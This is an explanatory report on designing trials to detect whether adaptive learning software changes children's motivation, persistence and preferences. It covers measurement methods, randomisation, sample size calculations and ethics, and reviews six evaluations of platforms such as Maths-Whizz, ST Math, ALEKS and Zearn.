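### The fall in performance during a test

To measure cognitive endurance, researchers can compare how well children answer early and late questions in the same test. The Indian endurance trial used this method with pupils in grades 1 to 5, so it is probably better suited to primary schools than most alternatives.

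Each child needs the questions in a different random order, because if the hard ones always came last, every child would seem to tire. Children also need plenty of time, or those who work slowly will leave the last questions blank. Brown and colleagues gave unannounced tests of 12 to 30 minutes. In the listening test, children heard short stories through headphones and answered simple questions by marking pictures. A recording set the pace so that children couldn't rush, and they didn't need to read.

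Suppose children who have never used the software get 70% of questions right at the start of the test and 60% at the end. The table shows three possible results for the software group.

| Group | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Software, result A | 70% | 56% | 14 points |
| Software, result B | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Software, result C | 74% | 60% | 14 points |

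The difference in endurance is the difference between the falls. For result A it is

(70 − 56) − (70 − 60) = 4 points

The groups started level, so the extra four points lost late in the test suggest lower endurance. In result B, the software group finishes just as low, but the gap was already there at the first questions:

(66 − 56) − (70 − 60) = 0 points

This suggests weaker skill or less effort throughout. A school that looked only at the last questions could not tell A from B.

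Result C is harder to interpret. The fall is as large as in A, but the software group starts higher and ends level with the others. Perhaps these children tried harder at first and used up their energy, as the Indian pupils may have done when they could win toys. Researchers can be confident about endurance only when the groups start at about the same level.

The size of the fall in performance depends heavily on the test. In the Indian control group, performance fell by 18 percentage points in maths, 6 in listening and 3 on visual patterns. Maths would therefore be a good test for a reading app, but using it for Nora's game would break the rule about untrained tasks. Listening is the safer choice for her game, even though the fall is smaller. Because each new story gives children a fresh start, researchers should compare early and late questions about the same story.

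The measure can compare groups of children but is too imprecise to judge one child. If the score compares five early questions with five late ones, the fall in one child's score has a standard deviation of about 30 points from chance alone. For a four-point difference between two groups to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 450 children, or more if children vary in how quickly they tire.

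### Why questionnaires can mislead

Questionnaires are quick, and some work reasonably well with young children. Sulik, Finch and Obradović (2020), in *Moving beyond executive functions*, gave 569 Californian pupils in grades 3 to 5 a five-question survey, which asked, for example, whether they preferred a puzzle that was easy to solve or one that took hard work. Alpha was 0.83, and the answers slightly improved predictions of later maths scores, even after allowing for earlier ones. But children chose the challenging option 73% of the time, perhaps because saying you like hard puzzles takes no effort.

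A more serious problem is *reference bias*, which arises because people judge themselves by different standards. If Nora's friends do an hour of homework every night, she may call herself lazy for doing forty minutes. The same forty minutes would feel like hard work in a class where children do less homework.

Lira and colleagues found this pattern in data on 206,589 pupils at 562 Mexican high schools. Pupils with higher grades rated themselves as grittier, meaning more persistent towards long-term goals. But pupils with the same grades rated themselves lower when their year group had higher grades than the one before or after it at their school. In an American school district, only the grades of pupils in the same classes had this effect. Pupils with high-achieving classmates also thought that "a lot of homework" meant more hours. Lira and colleagues estimate that having peers one standard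 deviation stronger lowers a pupil's self-rating by 10% to 20% of a standard deviation.

Such a bias can reverse a comparison between schools. Among 1,278 pupils at 15 American charter schools, those who rated their own self-control higher than their schoolmates rated theirs were more likely to graduate from college within six years. Yet schools with higher average self-ratings had lower graduation rates. Higher scores on the Academic Diligence Task went with higher graduation rates both within and between schools.

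Software could change a child's behaviour and also the standard she judges it by. Suppose that in September Nora thinks a hard worker would spend 10 minutes on a difficult problem, and she spends 8. By June she spends 14 minutes, but thinks a hard worker would spend 20. If she rates her persistence as a proportion of her standard, her rating falls from 80% to 70%, although she persists for almost twice as long. Boon-Falleur and colleagues describe a similar result from a French anti-bullying programme. Pupils reported more violence afterwards, while teachers' reports and objective records showed less. The pupils had probably become better at recognising bullying.

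A questionnaire can also show a rise in motivation that didn't happen. *Perseverance in the classroom* (Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe, 2026) reports a trial, in 100 English primary schools, of lessons that taught children that intelligence grows with effort. Agreement with that idea rose by 0.42 standard deviations and reported intrinsic motivation by 0.13, but national test results did not change. The children may have become more motivated without scoring higher, or they may have learned which answers their teachers wanted, and the questionnaire can't show which.

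Specific questions such as "How many minutes did you spend on the last problem you found hard?" leave less room for a child's own standard than general ones such as "Do you work hard?" Researchers can also ask children in June to rate themselves as they were in September, using the standard they have now. In a study of interview training that Lira and colleagues cite, people rated their old skills lower after the course than they had before it. Improvement calculated from these revised ratings matched independent judges' assessments better than improvement calculated from the original ratings. However, such questions depend on memory, which makes them hard for a seven-year-old to answer.

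### What teachers and observers can add

Teachers' ratings clearly worked best of the measures Boon-Falleur and colleagues compared, although about two thirds of the 114 researchers they asked before analysing the data had picked the diligence task. One teacher per class scored each pupil from 1 to 5 on eleven statements about self-control and grit. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 or higher, and ratings by different teachers a year apart correlated at about 0.5. The ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.47 with the record of good behaviour, and were the only measure that consistently predicted whether grades would improve the next year. They cost about 13,000 euros to collect, compared with 50,000 for the diligence task.

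Still, predicting which pupils will do well is different from detecting how software has changed a class. A teacher who knows that Nora's class has a new program may look for improvement, or may base ratings on the program's progress reports. A high alpha doesn't rule out such bias, because a teacher who thinks well of a child may rate her highly on everything. Sulik and colleagues also warn that a pupil's gender and ethnicity can bias teachers' ratings.

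Outside observers can avoid some of these problems if they don't know who used the software. In the Indian trial, such observers sat at the back of ordinary lessons and recorded whether children carried out an instruction several minutes after hearing it, noticed a sound in the corridor, or fidgeted and looked out of the window. For *Patterns of Children’s Relationships With Parents and Teachers in Grade 1*, the adults who tested each child one-on-one answered the same five questions on persistence as the child's teacher. If teachers see a change and the testers don't, the teachers' expectations may explain the difference, or the change may appear only in class.

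### A battery for one lesson

A school could fit the most useful measures into 45 minutes. The adult in charge should be somebody the children don't associate with the software, and both groups should do everything in the same order.

| Minutes | What the children do | What the adults record |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Choose freely among paper puzzles, books and bricks | Each child's activity, once a minute |
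| 12 | Take a listening test with questions in random order | Correct answers early and late in each story |
| 10 | Choose easy or hard puzzles, with no points and a free skip, then meet one very hard puzzle | Hard puzzles chosen, skips, and whether they try again |
| 3 | Answer four specific questions | Recent effort, and what they wish they liked or did more |
| 5 | Settle in and change activities | Nothing |

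Free choice comes first because it is the main measure and children should not be tired or discouraged when they choose. The very hard puzzle comes late because failing at it could distort the results of whatever follows. The puzzle should be solvable, so that nobody has to deceive the children, and an adult should help them finish it before they answer the questions. Teachers can fill in their ratings on another day.

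The lesson has no room for the diligence task. A school that mainly worries about dull practice could use that task instead of the puzzles, after trying it with its own age group. The times are also a compromise, because the puzzles give only a rough score for each child and the listening test is as short as the shortest one in India. This combination of measures is new, so the school should run it twice in a few classes without the software before relying on it.

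The biggest omission is open-ended work. These 45 minutes don't show whether Nora can plan a board game, put up with not knowing what to do next, or return to the game the following week. To find out, the school could give every class the same two-week project, such as designing a game for younger children. Teachers would record who starts without being shown how, who goes back to the project in free time, and who decides for themselves that it is finished. Judges who don't know which classes used the software could then rate the games. This would take about ten lessons rather than one, but it is worth the time if the school's main fear is that short exercises will put children off projects.

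## Set up a comparison that can attribute the change to the software

Children change over a school year with or without software, so testing them in September and June isn't enough to show what the software did. *Promoting student well-being in schools* (2026) notes that well-being typically declines in secondary education, so a school that gives software to twelve-year-olds could blame the software for a decline that would have happened anyway.

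The reason for buying the software can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose in a typical week 30% of a class choose to read in a free half-hour. The head teacher visits in a bad week, sees 20% reading, and buys a reading app. Even if the app has no effect, the next count will probably be close to 30%, and the app will appear to have raised reading by half. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

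The school can solve both problems by measuring a comparison group of similar children at the same times. The best way to form that group is to draw lots.

### Decide what the other children will do

What the trial can show depends on what the comparison group does. If Nora's class gets an extra forty minutes of fraction software a week and the other class gets no extra maths, any difference between the classes could come from the software or from the additional maths time.

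*Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of software from that of extra practice in a trial with 4,024 boarding pupils in grades 4 to 6 in rural China. The trial assigned 352 classes to three groups. One group had a weekly 40-minute session of maths software, which gave virtual coins for right answers. Another did exercises on the same content, for the same time, in a paper workbook. The third had no extra session. In both kinds of session, the supervising adults kept children on task but did not answer questions about the maths.

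The software had no detectable effect on average test scores, but it made pupils like their ordinary maths class more. The gain in liking was about 2.7 percentile points over the workbook group and about the same over the group with no session, so extra time on maths doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest the pictures and game elements as possible causes. The trial had no removal phase, so the liking may not have lasted.

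To test for drift, a school will usually want to compare the software with workbooks, because children without the fraction software would realistically be doing fractions on paper. If the software would replace project work, the other classes should do projects.

### Draw lots for pupils, classes or schools

Randomly assigning individual pupils requires the fewest children. De Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, did this with 1,528 pupils in 15 Indian schools. Within each class, a random half of the pupils used maths software that set exercises at their own level, while the rest used the same software with exercises for their grade. Neither pupils nor teachers knew who had which version.

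This wouldn't work for coins, because Oliver would ask why Nora had a trophy and he didn't. Children also choose activities together, so if the software made Nora like puzzles more, Oliver might join her and the difference between them would disappear. When children can see the feature under test or copy its effects, the school should assign whole classes by lot. If classes mix a lot or share teachers, assigning whole schools by lot is safer, though it requires many more children.

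When there are few classes, random assignment can still produce groups that differ from the start. A simple precaution is to pair classes from the same year with similar starting scores, then toss a coin to decide which class in each pair uses the software.

Drawing lots is also a fair way to allocate something scarce. In *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2017), applicants in urban India entered a lottery for vouchers to an after-school program built around adaptive software. A school with thirty tablets and sixty interested families could do the same.

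### Measure first and allow at least a term

Ma and colleagues surveyed pupils in October, then drew lots, and started the sessions in November. This order matters because a child who already knows her class will get the tablets may answer differently, and so may her teacher.

The software should run for at least a term, so that the novelty can fade and any slow shift in preferences can show. A short measurement halfway through is useful too. If the software classes are far ahead at that point but level with the comparison classes at the end, the early lead was probably due to novelty.

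### Take the software away

In the removal phase that follows, all the classes return to the same lessons and nobody can earn coins any more. The school should close the children's accounts, or at least record who keeps playing at home.

The timing of the measurements can change the conclusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that in the first 4 weeks after the Freadom reading contest, pupils from the contest schools finished about 0.045 more stories a week than pupils from the other schools. Over the following 8 weeks, the gap was about 0.015 stories a week. Counting only the first month would have overstated the contest's lasting effect. A school should measure in the first week or two after removing the software, and again about three months later.

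If the software is removed abruptly, later measurements can reflect children's annoyance at losing it. The first AI-help experiment by Liu and colleagues had this problem, because the assistant was removed without warning while the control group lost nothing. A school can follow their second experiment and take something away from both groups, for example by giving the comparison classes an attractive puzzle book and collecting it on the day the software is removed. It should also tell all the children a week in advance and let a few ordinary days pass before the first measurement.

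How the gap changes over time helps identify its cause. A gap that is wide in the first week and gone by the third suggests annoyance or a brief sense that ordinary work was dull by contrast. A gap that remains after three months is drift, and if it has grown, children may be avoiding projects and getting worse at them as a result.

### Change one feature at a time

A trial of software against ordinary lessons measures only the effect of the whole package. In the voucher lottery, winners scored 0.36 standard deviations higher in maths after four and a half months, but they received extra teaching time and adult support as well as adaptive software.

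De Barros and Ganimian used the same software, Mindspark, and varied only whether it matched exercises to each pupil's level. After nine months this feature had raised average maths scores by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.13. Pupils who began in the bottom quarter gained 0.22. The schools chose their pupils by entrance exam, so pupils' levels may have varied less than in an ordinary school, leaving the software less to adapt to. Still, the result shows the risk of crediting a whole program's effect to its best-known feature. *Which Students Benefit from Independent Practice?* (de Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam, 2021) reports a similar trial with 4,461 pupils, which made practice exercises compulsory for one group and found no effect on maths after six months.

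The same method can isolate a cause of drift. Each row of this table describes a comparison between two groups of classes, called *arms*.

| Suspected cause | One arm | Other arm | Keep the same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Coins and trophies | No coins, but the same messages about right answers | Tasks and minutes |
| Personalised content | Tasks chosen from the child's history | Tasks chosen at random | Library and minutes |
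| Instant answers | Answer available at once | Answer available only after an attempt | Problems and wording of the help |

The last column is the hardest to get right. Children who must attempt a problem before seeing the answer will get through fewer problems in twenty minutes. The school can hold either the minutes or the number of problems constant, but not both, and it has to choose before the trial starts. Random content may also reduce use, as it did on the Indian video platform, but fixed sessions in class prevent this. To test the effect of a library with unequal numbers of puzzles and projects, the trial would need a third arm with equal numbers of each.

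One trial can test two features at once. Suppose 60 classes take part, and the school draws lots for coins and, separately, for instant answers:

| | Answer at once | Answer after an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 15 classes | 15 classes |
| **No coins** | 15 classes | 15 classes |

Both comparisons use all 60 classes, 30 against 30 each time. But this works well only if coins have about the same effect with either kind of help. Testing whether they do takes about four times as many classes for an effect of the same size, because the researchers have to compare two differences, each based on half the classes.

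### How many classes the trial needs

The calculation starts with the smallest effect worth detecting. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. If the school draws lots for individual pupils, it needs

pupils per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. A *standard error* is the typical amount by which chance shifts the result. The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test, in which a difference counts as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the trial would detect it only half the time. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of detecting it to 80%, known as 80% *power*.

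Liu and colleagues' first experiment found an effect of 0.27 on skipping, though its exclusion rule may have inflated the figure. For an effect of that size,

2 × 2.8² / 0.27² ≈ 215 pupils per arm

Their second fraction experiment found 0.10. Halving an effect quadruples the number of pupils, so this smaller one needs about 1,570 per arm.

If the school draws lots for whole classes, it needs more children. Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and a set of jokes, so a twenty-fifth child from the same class adds less information than a child from somewhere else. The formula allows for this with the *design effect*:

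design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The letter n is the number of pupils measured in each class. The Greek letter ρ is the *within-class correlation*, the share of all the variation between children that lies between classes. At 0, classmates are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all have the same score. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is

1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4

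To detect an effect of d = 0.27, the school needs 215 × 3.4 ≈ 732 pupils per arm, or 30 classes. To detect an effect of d = 0.10, it needs 214 classes per arm.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which researchers have to guess in advance. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025) reports it for measures of mental health and behaviour in five British trials. Most values were below 0.04 when pupils answered for themselves, but class-level values reached 0.2 when teachers rated them, because one teacher often rates the whole class. *Between-School Variation in Students' Achievement, Motivation, Affect, and Learning Strategies* (Brunner, Keller and colleagues, 2018) uses surveys of 15-year-olds around the world and reports a median correlation between pupils at the same school of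 0.02 for perseverance and 0.40 for achievement.

| Within-class correlation | Classes per arm for d = 0.27 | Classes per arm for d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13 | 93 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 124 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 214 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 365 |

A correlation of 0.10 is a reasonable precaution until a pilot study supplies a better estimate. The figure of 0.02 comes from questionnaires, where reference bias can hide real differences between schools. Free choice could also have a higher correlation, since one popular child at the brick table may attract six others. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that even a low correlation matters in large groups. With a correlation of 0.02, drawing lots for whole schools of 300 would multiply the number of pupils needed by seven.

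Using the September scores in the analysis reduces the number of classes needed. If September and June scores correlate at 0.5 for both classes and individual children, about the year-to-year correlation the French study found for the diligence task, the trial needs only 1 − 0.5² = 75% as many classes, or 22 per arm instead of 30. Testing fewer children in more classes also saves effort. With 12 randomly chosen pupils per class, each arm needs 38 classes instead of 30 but only 456 children instead of 750, which is worthwhile when an observer has to watch each child.

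The study also needs to allow for some pupils leaving. Ma and colleagues planned for 5% to leave and lost 2.4%, while de Barros and Ganimian lost 29%.

One school can't run such a trial alone. With three classes per arm and no September scores, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 or larger, and the true limit is higher because the formula assumes many classes. It would do better to join with other schools or ask the supplier to organise the trial, since the supplier can switch features on and off for hundreds of classes.

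### Ways the result can mislead

**More children leave one group than the other.** This can make the software seem to motivate children more than it does. The first sign is a difference between the groups in the share of children lost, or in the September scores of those who left. De Barros and Ganimian's study lost 28% of one group and 31% of the other, a difference that could be due to chance. They also calculated how much it could affect their results. One way to do this is to remove the best scorers from the group that kept more pupils until both groups have lost the same share, compare the groups, then put those pupils back and repeat the comparison with the worst scorers removed instead. If the result holds in both comparisons, the extra dropout probably doesn't explain it.

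Children who stop using the software must stay in the analysis, in the group they were assigned to by lot. Agrawal and colleagues counted pupils who never opened the app as having read zero stories, because leaving them out would have removed the children the prize did not interest. For free-choice measures, a researcher has to go and observe the children who stopped.

**Teachers compensate.** A teacher whose class loses the lottery for coins may feel sorry for the children and hand out stickers, which could hide any harm the coins do. De Barros and Ganimian thought this unlikely in their trial, partly because teachers didn't know which pupils had which version. Teachers will notice coins, so the school should ask every teacher to keep a short weekly record of prizes and projects. If prizes become more common in the classes without coins, the trial is comparing two kinds of reward.

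**Researchers measure ten things and report one.** If the software changes nothing and the ten scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes the 5% test is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The rise in liking for maths in the Chinese trial deserves some caution because Ma and colleagues named test scores as their main outcome in advance and did not adjust the other results for the number of statistical tests.

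The best protection is to register the trial publicly before it starts and name one main outcome, so that readers can compare the plan with the report. In *Do Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, De Barros, Ganimian and Muralidharan (2024) registered an experiment with 3,331 pupils and four versions of the software, whereas the 2023 paper describes 1,528 pupils and two versions. The difference is probably innocent, since two of four equal groups would contain about that many pupils, but without the registration readers would not know to ask about the other two versions.

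### If the school cannot draw lots for a separate group

A school that wants every class to have the software can stagger its introduction. Four classes might start in September, four in January and four after Easter. In December, the school compares the first four with the eight still waiting. If the school draws lots to decide the order, this is still a randomised trial. The comparison works only if waiting itself doesn't change children, as it could if their teachers started handing out coins early. The school also has to allow for the time of year in its analysis, because more classes have the software in June than in September.

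Staggering is particularly weak for studying drift because, once every class has started, there is no comparison group for estimating how the children would have developed without the software. The school can still fit in a short removal phase if the first four classes stop using the software in February, while the last four are still waiting to start.

Often a head teacher lets the keenest teachers go first. The school can then compare changes rather than levels. Suppose children in the early classes chose projects 50% of the time in September and 40% in December, while in the waiting classes the figure fell from 46% to 41%. The estimated effect is

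(40 − 50) − (41 − 46) = −5 percentage points

This calculation assumes that without the software both groups would have changed by the same amount. Measuring everyone twice before the first class starts using the software gives a partial check. If the early classes were already losing interest in projects faster than the later ones, the assumption is probably wrong. The same calculation and assumption apply when a school compares itself with a similar one nearby.

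Some schools give software only to children who score below a cut-off, say 40 marks on a maths test. Researchers can then compare children who scored 38 or 39 with those who scored 40 or 41, since a difference of a mark or two is mostly luck. The comparison works only if nothing else changes at 40, such as access to a teaching assistant, and nobody altered marks to move children across the cut-off. It also needs many children near the cut-off, and it reveals little about children who scored much higher or lower.

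Comparing this year's pupils with last year's is easier, provided the school took the same measurements last year. But a new teacher, a new playground or any other relevant change could easily account for a difference between the two years.

Switching the software on and off in the same classes every few weeks is a sensible way to find out whether coins increase that week's practice, because each class serves as its own comparison. But the design assumes that the effect disappears when the software is off. Drift by definition persists, so the design is poorly suited to finding out whether coins change what children like.

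### Consent and what the children are owed

De Barros and Ganimian asked principals and teachers for consent. That may be enough when two versions of a maths program differ only in the level of the exercises. If researchers suspect that software could make children less willing to do projects, they should also ask the parents, and ask the children in words they understand. Nora should be able to refuse the measurements without missing the lesson or having to explain why. An ethics committee with no stake in the product should review the plan, as university committees did for Liu and Agrawal.

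Researchers should ask families to take part before drawing lots to assign them to groups. If they ask afterwards, families who know they are in the group without tablets may refuse more often, and the two groups would then differ from the start.

Researchers will find it difficult to be honest about the study's purpose without influencing the result. A child who hears that earning coins might make her like fractions less may try to prove them wrong. Researchers can tell parents exactly what they suspect, and tell children that they want to know how different kinds of practice affect what people like doing. They should explain the rest to the children after the last measurement.

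Children in the comparison group should get lessons at least as good as those they would otherwise have had. They should not spend the term on dull worksheets to make the software look better. If the software helps, they should get it too. In one of the British trials that Parker and colleagues reanalysed, the comparison schools were on a waiting list for the anti-bullying program that the other schools received. In a study of drift, the wait has to last until the final measurement, which may be three months after the removal phase begins. The school should tell families this at the start.

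The school also has a duty to the children who use the software. It should decide in advance what result at the halfway measurement would make it stop, and who will look at that result. If children have lost interest in projects by the end, the school should use part of the next term to rebuild it. And if Oliver has started to enjoy reading, taking away his app for three months does him some harm, so he should have plenty of paper books at the right level while he waits.

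The size of the trial is also an ethical matter. A trial that is larger than necessary exposes more children to possible harm. If it has too few classes, the school asks families to accept that risk and uses lesson time for tests, but probably still can't tell them whether the software changed their children.

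## What evaluations of adaptive platforms have found

Most large trials of adaptive platforms test whether children learn more. Five questions help to judge whether such a trial could also detect drift in children's motivation, persistence or preferences. Did the researchers measure motivation or persistence? Did they observe what children did or give them a questionnaire? Did they take measurements outside the software? Did they measure again after children stopped using it? How long did they follow the children?

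Five of the six evaluations below measured motivation or something close to it. Only one of those five also observed what pupils chose to do, and none includes motivation results from months after pupils stopped using the software.

### A school year with Maths-Whizz

Maths-Whizz tests each pupil to work out a "maths age", then picks lessons to fill gaps in the pupil's knowledge. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 10,369 pupils aged 6 to 10 in 63 English primary schools. Some schools, chosen at random, gave the program to Years 2 and 4, and the rest gave it to Years 3 and 5, allowing a comparison between Year 4 pupils who used it and Year 4 pupils in the other schools.

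Pupils given Maths-Whizz made about one extra month's progress in maths over the school year, an effect size of 0.08, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*. Pupils eligible for free school meals made two extra months' progress (0.14). The foundation, which funded the trial, reports in *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* that pupils used the program for an average of 32 minutes a week, less than the recommended 45 to 60. They used it on top of their usual maths lessons, so extra practice may explain some of the gain.

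The trial also measured motivation. Its protocol, Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues' *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, describes an 18-item questionnaire on how much pupils enjoy maths and how good they think they are at it (self-efficacy). Pupils in Years 3 to 5 were due to answer it in the summer of 2025, while they still had access to the program. Aston and colleagues found small positive effects on both enjoyment and self-efficacy, but they don't give the sizes in their summary.

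The questions measured enjoyment of maths in general, not just of the software. But the Education Endowment Foundation reports that pupils particularly liked the game elements, and if part of maths has become a game, a child can honestly say that she enjoys maths more. Suppose Nora rates her enjoyment at 3.2 out of 5 before the program, 3.6 in June while she is using it, and 3.0 the following autumn, after the school has cancelled its subscription. If similar children without the program stay at 3.2, a survey would show a gain of 0.4 in June but a loss of 0.2 in autumn.

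### ST Math and belief in one's own ability

In ST Math, children solve puzzles to get a penguin called JiJi off the screen. In one fraction puzzle, JiJi stands on a row of rolled-up tyres, each worth a third. The child places a balloon basket where she thinks the penguin will end up when the tyres unroll. If she has added the thirds wrongly, the basket floats away without JiJi.

Rutherford, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impact on mathematics self-beliefs from a mastery-based mathematics software*, expected the design of ST Math to make children more confident. The first level of each game is usually easy, the difficulty rises in small steps, and the animation shows why an answer was wrong. They used a trial in Southern California that had randomly assigned schools to start ST Math either in grades 2 and 3 or in grades 4 and 5. In the spring of 2011, 331 fifth-graders in 18 of the schools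 answered five questions, such as how good they were at maths, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had used ST Math for two years averaged 5.45, compared with 5.04 for those who had not. After adjusting for earlier test scores and background, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations.

Weaker pupils seem to have gained the most. The estimated effect was 0.77 standard deviations for a child whose earlier maths score was two standard deviations below average, and only 0.03 for a child equally far above it. Few children score that low, so the 0.77 depends heavily on the straight line the researchers fitted to everyone's results. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a child who seldom succeeds in class has more to learn about herself from passing level after level.

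The study can't show that the three design features caused the gain. Teachers mostly took the time for ST Math from other subjects, such as language arts and science, so these pupils also did more maths. The pupils who answered the questions had higher test scores than their schoolmates, which may have made the effect look smaller, since weaker pupils gained more.

The evidence doesn't support Rutherford and colleagues' further conclusion that ST Math improved test scores by raising children's belief in their ability. In this sample, pupils who used ST Math didn't score detectably higher. The researchers also measured belief and test scores in the same spring, so children may have believed in themselves because they were doing well.

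Belief in one's ability is also not the same as intrinsic motivation. Nora could be certain that she is good at fractions and still never choose to work on them.

### Two studies of intrinsic motivation

Eight Dutch primary schools each introduced their own version of personalised learning in four subjects. Researchers followed 588 pupils aged 7 to 12 and 82 teachers for three years. They found improvements in maths and spelling but could not confirm any effect on intrinsic motivation. The study was unusually long for research on primary pupils. A large, general fall in motivation would probably have shown up, but a modest change might have been missed. Because the versions differed, a rise in one school could also have cancelled out a fall in another.

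The second study is much smaller. *Effectiveness of a Numeracy Intelligent Tutoring System in Kindergarten* (Grimes, Park and colleagues, 2021) tested Native Numbers, an iPad program that teaches the numbers one to nine, with 46 children at a private school in the United States. The researchers randomly chose which children used the program first and which waited. The study repeated an earlier one that had found a very large gain in numeracy. Numeracy improved again, but by much less, and the two groups did not differ significantly in intrinsic motivation.

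We can learn almost nothing about the program from that last result, because both groups had used it by the final comparison. Each child answered the motivation questions just before starting Native Numbers and again when she finished, so the waiting group had also used the program by the time it answered again. Within the first group, motivation for maths rose (p = 0.047), but the study did not compare this group with children who had not used the program over the same weeks.

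Young children also struggled with the questions. When the researchers tried them on nine kindergartners, children who liked ice cream answered "very true" to "I do not like ice-cream". The researchers shortened the questionnaire, which made it less tiring but may not have made it less confusing.

The study nearly had a proper removal phase. The researchers deleted the program from each child's iPad when the child had completed it, and at least four weeks later they tested children from the first group again, but only on numeracy and mathematical language. If they had also put out number games and picture books and watched what the children chose, they would have had rare evidence about behaviour after the software was gone.

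### What test scores leave out

Excellent test results in a trial, like Alpha School's scores, may not show what pupils will choose to do later. A trial in the Dominican Republic shows how much a few measures besides test scores can add. Lopez and Pineda (2026), in *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, studied 1,333 ninth-graders, mostly 14 or 15 years old, in 38 classes. Nineteen classes, chosen at random, spent two of their seven weekly hours of maths on an adaptive program called ALEKS for about six months. In nine of these classes, some pupils also had small-group tutoring.

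The software on its own clearly raised maths scores, which ended up 0.29 standard deviations higher than in ordinary classes. With tutoring added, the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

But Lopez and Pineda also gave pupils a choice, in a task adapted from the Turkish experiment with number grids. After answering a logic question, a pupil could try another of the same difficulty, try a harder one or give up.

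| Choice | Ordinary classes | Difference in classes with software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Another question of the same difficulty | 43% | 9 points higher |
| A harder question | 38% | 10 points lower |
| Give up | 19% | No change |

In a class of thirty, about three fewer pupils would choose the harder question. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true fall could be from about 1 to 18 percentage points. In the classes that also had tutoring, the fall was 7 points, which is weaker evidence of the same effect.

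Pupils showed less interest in difficult work but were no more likely to give up, so the task doesn't show a fall in persistence. Lopez and Pineda suggest that pupils who always get exercises at their own level may become less willing to take on harder ones. Another possible explanation is that pupils wanted to avoid losing progress. In group discussions, they complained that ALEKS jumped in difficulty and took away progress after mistakes. A pupil who is used to this has a good reason to stay at a level she can manage, even if she would enjoy a challenge when she had no progress to lose.

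The shift away from harder questions could also be due to chance. Lopez and Pineda call these outcomes exploratory, and their appendix reports 30 of them, so one or two would probably pass a 5% test even if the software had no effect. In the classes with software alone, two results passed: this shift and a fall in how important pupils thought maths was. The choice task result still deserves attention because the task measured behaviour and earlier research gives some reason to expect such a change.

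A questionnaire on motivation alone would have missed the change. Reported enjoyment of maths hardly changed, and the estimated effect on intrinsic motivation was −0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about −0.19 to 0.14. Lopez and Pineda note that a trial of a game-based maths platform in Chile also found no effect on intrinsic motivation. The surveys took place in May 2024, and the last scheduled ALEKS session was on 3 May, so the choice task measured pupils' behaviour within a few weeks of stopping. Nobody checked whether they were still avoiding harder questions when the next school year began.

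The tutoring result may also be relevant to persistence. Pupils in classes with a tutor spent less time on ALEKS, even if they received no tutoring themselves. Lopez and Pineda think that having somebody to explain things may have made pupils less patient with the program's frustrations. They can't establish this from their data, but it resembles the worry about instant help from a hint button.

The largest of the six evaluations provides no evidence about motivation. Pane, Doss and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, randomly assigned 64 schools in a Texas city to use Zearn or continue as usual. The main analysis covered 10,577 pupils. After two years, pupils in Zearn schools scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on the state maths test, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second test showed a significant gain of 0.11, but the researchers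 had specified in advance that the state test was their main outcome.

The Zearn trial's researchers also collected records of software use, surveyed teachers and interviewed staff at six schools. They do not list any questions to pupils about their motivation or any test of their persistence outside the software. This is a pity, because Zearn offered prizes each spring to pupils, classes and schools for completing lessons, so the trial could have tested whether the prizes undermined pupils' motivation.

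A trial like this leaves out motivation for practical reasons. Pane and colleagues limited themselves to two main questions because each additional question would have made it harder to confirm a real effect on test scores. They also used no data that identified individual pupils, so the review boards did not require parental consent. Giving ten thousand children a questionnaire might have made consent necessary. Many comparison schools also used other adaptive maths programs, so even with a good measure of motivation, the trial would partly have compared Zearn with its competitors.

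### The six evaluations side by side

| Program | Motivation or persistence measured? | Behaviour or questionnaire? | Outside the software? | After it was withdrawn? | For how long? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths-Whizz, England | Enjoyment and belief in own ability | Questionnaire | Yes | None reported | One school year, during use | Small rises in both |
| ST Math, California | Belief in own ability only | Questionnaire | Yes | No | Two years, during use | Rise of 0.37 standard deviations |
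| Personalised learning, Netherlands | Intrinsic motivation | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Three years | No confirmed effect |
| Native Numbers, United States | Intrinsic motivation | Questionnaire | Yes | No, only numeracy and language | Until each child finished the program | No informative comparison |
| ALEKS, Dominican Republic | Both | Both | Yes | Only within weeks of the last session | About six months | Fewer hard questions chosen; no change in giving up, enjoyment or intrinsic motivation |
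| Zearn, Texas | No | Neither | Not measured | Not measured | Two years | None |

The table omits Sumdog's *England Efficacy Study* (2025) because the study can't separate the software's effect from everything else that happened that year. Sumdog commissioned it from an outside evaluator, who used surveys of 239 pupils and test results from 499 in 14 schools. Attainment rose between the first and third terms, but it should rise over that period in any school, and Sumdog does not attribute the rise to the software alone.

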